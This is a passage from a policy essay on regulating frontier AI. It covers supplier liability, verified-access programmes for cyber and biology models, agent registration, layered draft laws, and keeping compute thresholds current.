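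The form of liability also affects whether firms look for misconduct. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, describes the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's point that a firm may avoid looking if it is liable however careful it was, because what it finds can be used against it in court. A duty to take reasonable steps avoids this problem, since a firm that monitors properly has a defence.

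Early online services faced more legal risk if they screened what users posted. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe like a bookseller because it believed the company did no screening. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers because the company screened messages. Congress overrode the second decision a year later. An AI law that punished model providers only for misuse they knew about would similarly reward those that kept no records.

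### Four suppliers and their duties

The table applies Kraakman's practical conditions to four kinds of supplier.

| Supplier | Can it detect misuse? | Can it prevent the harm? | Can offenders go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model provider** | Often, because it processes every request | It can refuse requests or close accounts | Yes, to open-weight models |
| **Cloud host** | Seldom, if it only rents out machines | It can shut the machines down | Yes, including to hosts abroad |
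| **DNA synthesis firm** | Often, because it sees what the customer orders | It can refuse to make the DNA | Only if other firms do not check |
| **Online platform** | Usually after someone complains | It can limit the spread of material | Yes, but often with a smaller audience |

**Model providers** have few legal duties to find out who their customers are. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but not to check customers' identities. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the largest models to reduce serious risks, and restricting access is one way to do that.

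American courts may be reluctant to create further duties. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the internet provider Cox, which record companies had sued over its customers' copyright infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is liable for its customers' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, a law firm's note, suggests that the ruling could affect generative AI services too. The ruling concerns copyright rather than hacking, but legislators who want AI suppliers to police their customers would be safer writing the duty into a statute.

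**Cloud hosts** came close to having such a duty. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American hosts verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required checks on customers who bought enough computing power to train a frontier model. The bill on remote access that the House passed in January 2026 concerns foreign users, as the Commerce Department's proposal did.

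None of these measures applies to Person D, who lives in Ohio and rents a few machines to run a finished model. A rule that reached Person D would have to cover small domestic customers, most of whom run things like websites and online shops. The host could record these customers' identities quite cheaply, but inspecting their work would be expensive and intrusive.

DNA synthesis firms fit Kraakman's conditions best. They make DNA to order. Many compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Few innocent customers want such sequences, so the checks inconvenience few people.

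In the US, these checks have rested mainly on voluntary guidance and conditions attached to federal research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the government's framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department make screening compulsory. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025. Voluntary checks protect little if a refused customer can order from a firm that does not screen.

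**Online platforms** have the most developed duties. American copyright law generally protects them from damages if they promptly remove infringing material after a complaint, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act sets a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images. In February 2026 the British government proposed a similar deadline. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal material and to tell users why they removed their posts. These duties limit the damage from a fake nude or an exposed identity, but usually only after publication.

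### Verified users and selected organisations

The same hacking skill can help defenders and attackers, so AI companies have begun to decide whether to help based partly on who is asking. OpenAI launched its programme for cybersecurity users in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak.

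Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October. The table compares the main programmes.

| Programme | Individuals can apply for | Only organisations can apply for |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, cybersecurity** | Defense Access, for work such as analysing malicious software and confirming suspected flaws | Red Team Access, for authorised test attacks; Specialized Access, for testing critical systems such as power grids |
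| **OpenAI, cybersecurity** | Daybreak Blue, with fewer refusals on some models | Daybreak Red, with fewer refusals on stronger models and access to specialised ones |
| **OpenAI, biology** | Nothing | GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model; a separate tier for general models |

An individual who applies to Anthropic must describe their security work and show government-issued photo identification, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. It normally keeps data on how participants use the models so that it can look for misuse. It forbids uses such as extortion and the mass destruction of data at every tier.

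The higher tiers require much more. For Red Team Access, an organisation must run background checks, control the devices its staff use and show that it does this kind of work professionally. A small testing firm without a recognised credential can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and has evidence of recent work. Anthropic allows up to 75 users per organisation at this level and 25 at the top level, where it reviews applications with the US government.

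OpenAI requires individuals who want trusted cyber access to have a paid plan and a physical security key. The key makes it harder for someone else to take over a verified account. Applicants must also pass an identity check that includes government identification, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must be at least 18, and the programme is not available in every region. Approved individuals still get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI relaxes those safeguards only for organisations with Daybreak Red, which need separate approval to use its GPT-6 Cyber model.

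OpenAI's biology programme is stricter. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit the model to approved staff in a secure setting. The programme opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate route for laboratories at American universities. Through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations can use OpenAI's general models for biology.

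These are actor-based rules that companies wrote for themselves. They have some advantages over a revenue threshold, because they consider professional experience and security as well as type of actor. Firm C could qualify for the middle tier at Anthropic if its business were testing computer systems. Person D could get only the lowest tier for cybersecurity and none for biology.

Excluding individuals is easier to defend in biology, where most serious research needs a laboratory and therefore an institution. In cybersecurity, many capable researchers work alone and earn rewards for reporting flaws to the companies affected. If a rule admits a mediocre firm to a higher tier than an excellent independent researcher, its criteria are wrong.

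An identity check tells a company who a customer is, but not what the customer intends to do. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks will not prevent all misuse, and says that they work together with its other safeguards. Identity checks should be most useful against people who fear that investigators could trace an attack back to them.

### Registering agents and setting access tiers

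In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that governments register AI agents much as they register companies. Each agent would have an identity linked to a person or business that others could sue. Anyone who did business with an agent would have to check its registration, as American employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work. If the agent broke the law, the government could revoke its registration, and law-abiding businesses would stop dealing with it.

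Suppose Person D's agent tries to rent 50 servers. The host would have to refuse an unregistered agent, and if the agent was registered, investigators could later trace the servers to Person D. But an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers doesn't need a contract with the hospital, so the hospital has no chance to check its registration. Registration would therefore help against attackers only when they need someone's cooperation.

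Hadfield also proposes registering frontier models. Developers would confidentially tell the government about each model's size, training data, tests and known risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, which would give foreign developers a reason to comply. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check too.

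Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want public bodies to decide who may use which systems. They propose three tiers. The first is for learning, and anyone could use its models anonymously. The second is for research and development, with stronger identity checks for more capable systems. The third is for frontier systems, which only vetted organisations could use, and their use would be recorded. Four factors would determine a system's tier: its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors indicated different tiers, the highest would apply, so a developer could not avoid checks by describing a powerful model as educational.

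Public tiers would be more consistent than separate company programmes, but downloadable models from abroad would seriously weaken them. Toh and Jain would ban publishing the weights of a third-tier model. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would probably belong in that tier, is already available for download, and its Chinese developer would not have to follow an American regulator's rules for its next model.

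### The suppliers that remain

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can use the model without going through the developer. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so verified access mostly delays when an ability becomes freely available. That delay is valuable if defenders use it to find and repair flaws first.

Some people who use open-weight models still rely on a company that can see their requests. The largest of these models do not fit on a home computer, so many people use them through a company that runs them and answers requests over the internet. That company can monitor and refuse requests much as Lab A can, and legislators could give it the same duties. A host that only rents out a machine sees much less, and someone who runs a smaller model at home needs neither kind of company.

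The remaining suppliers depend on the harm:

- **Extortion after a break-in:** Cryptocurrency exchanges that turn a ransom into cash usually have to identify their customers.
- **Production of a dangerous virus:** The offender still needs DNA, laboratory materials and equipment.
- **Publication of a fake nude or an anonymous writer's name:** The offender usually needs a platform to reach a large audience.

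Hacking into a computer system without demanding a ransom may need little beyond a computer and an internet connection. Open-weight models therefore weaken supplier controls most for hacking, which is also the harm that individuals can now most clearly cause alone. Controls on DNA suppliers would still work if everyone had an excellent biology model at home.

Zittrain expected that once central services disappeared, regulators would turn to software developers and ask for programs they could change or disable after installation. Developers of open-weight models cannot do this reliably, because users control their own copies. Regulators could ask the websites that distribute weights to remove a dangerous model, but anyone who already has a copy can post it elsewhere, much as new networks replaced Napster.

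### Surveillance, exclusion and private power

The digital rights group CDT (2012) warned that duties on suppliers force companies to monitor their users and lead them to block lawful material. This is a serious concern because even an accurate filter can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a model provider has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning attacks. A filter that catches 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 900 attackers and about 10,000 other users, so about 92 percent of the people flagged would be innocent.

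A supplier can reduce this harm by monitoring only the most dangerous functions and having a person review a flagged account before closing it. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the required records in cloud storage they control. These measures are more convincing for a few thousand security professionals than for millions of ordinary users, who did not ask for special access and may be discussing their health or marriage.

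Independent researchers complain that they must show identification and accept weaker tools, while a criminal can download an open-weight model without asking anyone. Companies can reply that their best models are still more capable than open-weight ones and that individuals can get access. OpenAI, for example, is working to relax the safeguards on its Astra models for approved individuals. A better remedy would be to let researchers qualify on their record of responsibly reporting flaws, whether or not they belong to an organisation.

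Private companies also make these decisions. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, sees promise in making firms enforce public rules when regulators lack resources, but warns that a badly designed system gives firms unaccountable power.

A company may normally choose its customers, and people who fail a check for access to its strongest models can still use its ordinary ones. These facts are a weaker justification for refusing someone when only a few companies have the strongest models and they all turn away the same people. Legislators could require published criteria, a reason for each refusal and an appeal to someone outside the company. American lenders already have to give reasons when they refuse credit, and an AI company could give reasons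 too without revealing how it detects impostors.

Government control would not necessarily be fairer. In June, for example, Lutnick's letter cut off Anthropic's customers. Hadfield suggests a middle course for AI regulation in general, in which the government sets the goals and licenses independent firms to work out and check the detailed requirements. Such firms could also verify security researchers, so that a researcher could show a passport to one verifier instead of sending a copy to every AI company.

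## Testing a draft law and keeping it current

Drafters can find many of a bill's gaps by applying it to a few invented people and firms. They also have to check when its duties begin and how its numerical thresholds can be changed, because a dangerous ability may spread before the law takes effect.

### A test to run before the vote

1. **Trace the harm from start to finish.** The theft of a model might begin with a bribe to an employee and end with a file on a server abroad.
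2. **Apply the text literally to actors near its edges.** These should include a laboratory without revenue, a small firm that uses someone else's model, and an individual.
3. **Write down what each actor owes, and from what date.** A firm can be covered and still owe nothing that affects the harm.
4. **Find the first point at which a duty would interrupt the harm.** If that point comes after the damage, the law can only punish or compensate.
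5. **Try to escape the law.** An engineer might stop a training run early or publish the weights, while a lawyer might split the company.
6. **Ask who decides whether a firm is covered.** If only the firm can tell, many firms may decide that they are not.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows why the last step is important. It requires employers to publish bias audits of certain tools, but employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered. Wright and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Outsiders could not tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law or did not use such a tool. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites this experience as a reason to prefer thresholds that outsiders can verify.

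### Five designs and two harms

The two test harms are the theft of a powerful model from its developer and a cyberattack by one person. Suppose Firm C uses its adapted model to test clients' defences and also rents the model to other security firms. The five designs work as follows:

- **Revenue plus compute:** Developers with more than $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations must secure its weights, publish a safety plan and report incidents.
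- **Spending:** The same duties apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year.
- **Use category:** Anyone who uses AI professionally to test other people's computers must get the owner's written permission, supervise the work and keep logs.
- **Offence:** Nobody may break into a computer or copy its contents without permission.
- **Supplier duties:** Anyone who runs a powerful model for customers must verify those who want advanced hacking functions, and must stop misuse.

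| Design | Lab A owes | Lab B owes | Firm C owes | Person D owes | Harm missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Revenue plus compute** | Security, a safety plan and incident reports | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Theft from Lab B; Person D's attack |
| **Spending** | The same | The same as Lab A | Nothing | Nothing | Theft from a lab that spends less; Person D's attack |
| **Use category** | Permission and logs, if it tests clients' systems | Nothing | Permission, supervision and logs | Nothing | Theft from either lab; Person D's attack |
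| **Offence** | Not to break in | Not to break in | Not to break in | Not to break in | Theft or attacks by people who do not expect to be caught |
| **Supplier duties** | Checks on customers | Nothing until it has customers | Checks on customers | Nothing, but a supplier may refuse service | Theft from either lab; Person D's attack with a downloaded model |

Suppose a criminal group bribes an engineer to copy an unreleased model. The revenue design would require Lab A to limit what one engineer can copy, but would leave Lab B's equally powerful model unprotected. The spending design would protect both labs' models, but not the model of a start-up that spent $900 million. The offence would let prosecutors charge the engineer, but only after the weights had been stolen.

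For an attack on a hospital, the results are almost reversed. The rules on large developers do not bind the attacker. Supplier duties can stop Person D as long as they need a subscription, and the offence applies whichever model they use. The use category helps only if the attacker works in the trade. For example, an employee of Firm C who turned its tools on a hospital would have to get past a supervisor and a log.

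The two harms are also connected. If the thieves publish the stolen weights, Person D can download a model better than any openly released one, without going through a supplier that could refuse. Poor security at one laboratory can therefore defeat customer checks everywhere else.

### A draft in four layers

A drafter can combine the designs so that one layer covers what another misses. The costs below are assumptions for comparing the layers, not estimates of what any bill would cost.

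| Layer | Whom it binds | Main duties | Yearly cost under simple assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large developers** | Anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development last year, or plans to this year | Secure weights, follow a safety plan, report incidents, pass an outside audit | $50 million (10 developers at $5 million each) |
| **Narrow offences** | Everyone | Do not break into computers, steal weights or publish sexual deepfakes | $50 million (1,000 prosecutions at $50,000 each) |
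| **Suppliers** | Companies that run powerful models for others, DNA synthesis firms and online platforms | Check users of the most dangerous functions, screen DNA orders, remove illegal material | $5 million for model providers (100,000 identity checks at $50 each), plus the other duties |
| **Public defences** | Government agencies, with help from developers | Find and repair flaws in widely used software | $200 million (2,000 grants of $100,000) |

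Some large developers object to the cost and the risk of delay. To address such opposition, California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

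Safety groups, by contrast, object that companies should not write their own rules. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. These would strengthen the first layer, but officials would need enough expertise to set good standards.

Penalties also have to exceed what a developer saves by disobeying. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer that could save $5 million a year by ignoring a duty might accept one such fine. The June federal draft would have allowed up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Over a year, that could reach $365 million, or about 1.8 percent of Lab A's revenue.

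**Narrow offences.** Civil liberties groups and technology companies object when an offence could cover lawful speech or research. Break-ins are already illegal, so the drafter should add an offence only where prosecutors have no existing one to charge. A new offence costs little to enact, but it may change very little without more investigators.

**Suppliers.** Privacy groups object to identity checks, and independent researchers object to losing access. Both objections grow stronger as more people are checked. If a law required checks on all 10 million users of a service instead of only the 100,000 who use its riskiest functions, the cost would rise from $5 million to $500 million, and millions of people would have to hand over identity documents to use a chatbot.

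**Public defences.** The June federal draft included modest public defences. It would have authorised grants to people who maintain critical open-source software and required frontier developers to give them controlled access to models for security work, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Objections may come from legislators who want to limit spending and from developers who don't want to provide the access.

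This last layer matters most when attackers change tools. Suppose 1,000 people attempt attacks, 600 with commercial services and 400 with downloaded models. If suppliers stop 80 percent of the first group, 520 attempts remain. If better software then stops half of those, 260 succeed. If everyone switches to downloaded models, the suppliers stop nobody, but better software still cuts successful attacks from 1,000 to 500.

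### How an 18-month delay can outlast a capability

Even a complete set of layers has no effect until the duties begin. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on November 19, 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, draft text on December 2. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt dangerous models, but most other measures would start 18 months later, as Hashim and colleagues point out.

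Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking ability on the day the law passes. If open-weight models trail closed ones by three months, anyone can download a model with that ability in month 3. The duties begin in month 18, 15 months later. In general, if the duties begin *D* months after the law passes and open-weight models lag by *L* months, the ability is public for *D* − *L* months before the duties begin.

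| Lag of downloadable models | When the ability becomes public | Gap before the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | Month 3 | 15 months |
| **6 to 7 months, the recent lag in cybersecurity** | Month 6 to 7 | 11 to 12 months |
| **12 months** | Month 12 | 6 months |
| **18 months** | Month 18 | None |

The calculation assumes that the lag stays constant and applies to this ability, that some developer publishes the weights, and that officials do not delay publication by using their emergency power. The last two assumptions could fail. Developers may decide that a model is too dangerous to publish, and a halt to a closed model could slow competitors that learn from its output. But an American order could not make a Chinese developer withhold its own model.

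The problem also affects abilities that appear after the law passes. With a three-month lag, any ability that appears in the first 15 months becomes public before the duties begin. With a 12-month lag, only abilities that appear in the first six months do.

A law that starts earlier could make the first developer of a capability test the model, warn the authorities and let defenders repair their software before everyone else has the same ability, though it would not keep the capability closed forever. If the others are three months behind, the law has to take effect within three months to do this. SB 53 came close, taking effect on January 1, 2026, after Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

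Drafters can therefore give duties different starting dates. Incident reports and basic security could begin after 90 days, because large developers already do much of this work. Detailed audits may have to wait for standards, as Europe found when it postponed its rules on high-risk uses. But it is hard to justify delaying every duty that long. In early December the White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Completing an audit takes much longer than hiring an auditor, but hiring one does not take 18 months.

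### Four ways to keep a trigger current

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." Its first report is due by January 1, 2027. The state's register entry, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filed report as of August 2026.

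The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, directs the department to aim for definitions that are simple, that firms can apply before training or release, and that outsiders can verify. These aims can conflict with accuracy. For example, a test of a model's hacking skill may measure danger better than training compute does, but its results come later.

The department can only recommend changes, and only the Legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power. If the department recommends a lower compute threshold in January 2027, the Legislature might pass it that September and have it take effect in January 2028. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a model that needed 10^26 operations in January 2027 would need only about 3.5 × 10^25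 a year later. The recommended threshold could easily be out of date when it becomes law.

An agency can change a threshold faster than a legislature can. An amended version of SB 1047 would have required a new state division to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. In Europe, the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky ones.

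The main objection to letting an agency change the threshold is that officials could extend costly duties to firms that legislators meant to leave out. A developer might also start a training run under one rule and finish it under another. Legislators could reduce both risks by limiting changes to a factor of ten in either direction, requiring 90 days' notice, and applying the new threshold only to runs that begin afterwards.

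*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a way to replace the metric as well as the number. Replacing the metric is a larger power, because switching from compute to test scores could bring a completely different group of firms under the law. Legislators could require their own approval for such a switch and leave smaller adjustments to the agency.

**Definitions relative to the best models.** A law could use the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* and cover every model no more than a year behind the best. Suppose the best model scored 300 on a capability index a year ago and the best now scores 340. The law would cover models that score 300 or more, and this threshold would rise without a new vote as models improved.

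But this line also depends on the pace of progress. If the best model had improved only from 300 to 305, the law might cover just a few models. A developer cannot know before training whether the law will cover its model, because that depends on its competitors. A model that drops out of the class can still hack as well as before. A relative definition is therefore better for deciding which models to check for new dangers than for deciding when to end precautions against a known one.

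Because general scores can miss a specialised model, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that separate thresholds for particular dangers could supplement the definition.

**Expiry dates.** Legislators must reconsider a clause that expires, such as the June federal draft's block on state AI laws, if they want to keep it. But useful protections may expire because legislators are busy or divided. In autumn 2025, legal protections for American companies that share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks because Congress did not renew them in time.

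An expiry date is safer on a threshold than on the duties. A statute could provide that a compute threshold expires after three years unless legislators renew it, and that coverage then depends on the spending test alone. The largest developers would keep their duties even if legislators did nothing.

### Flexibility and legal certainty

Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Flexible thresholds make early action less risky because officials can correct mistakes. But such thresholds also make it harder for firms to plan, which matters because a developer may need to order chips and arrange financing long before a training run.

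How much flexibility is acceptable depends on whom the rule binds. Ten large developers can pay lawyers to read an agency's notices, so agencies should have some freedom to adjust thresholds for large developers. Legislators should define criminal offences themselves, because Person D cannot pay lawyers to do this and people should be able to learn from the statute itself what could send them to prison.

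Officials also need to retest a threshold when the duties attached to it change. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards. A threshold that was reasonable for making firms publish documents may cover too many firms once they have to meet binding standards, or leave out a laboratory where those standards are most needed.

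A threshold can also cover firms that pose little risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting technically knowledgeable regulators exempt these firms quickly. To prevent favouritism, regulators could publish their reasons for each exemption and set an end date for it.

### Signs that a trigger has gone stale

Reviewers should look for the following signs, which call for different repairs.

- **Models below the line are as risky as models above it.** The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) noted that SB 53's threshold would miss DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. Legislators may need a lower number or a different metric.
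- **Most covered firms are no longer near the frontier.** As computing gets cheaper, more firms cross a fixed line, which Orrick calls "scope creep". A spending test or a higher number can remove firms that pose little risk.
- **Developers improve their models mainly in ways the law does not count.** If most gains come from giving a model more time to answer, a higher or lower limit on training compute will not solve the problem.
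- **Many firms stop just short of the threshold.** Reviewers can compare the number of training runs at 0.9 to 1 times the limit with the number at 1 to 1.1 times. A sharp drop at the limit suggests avoidance.
- **Few firms report, and nobody can say how many should have.** The law then needs a trigger that outsiders can check, or a duty on firms to explain why they think they are exempt.
- **Most serious incidents involve people who owe no duties.** Moving a threshold for developers will not help if individuals with downloaded models cause the harm. Legislators should look instead at offences, the remaining suppliers and public defences.

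A review clause can require officials to publish figures on each of these signs every year, even when they recommend no change. Legislators and outside researchers could then judge whether a threshold still works, rather than rely on the agency's conclusion.
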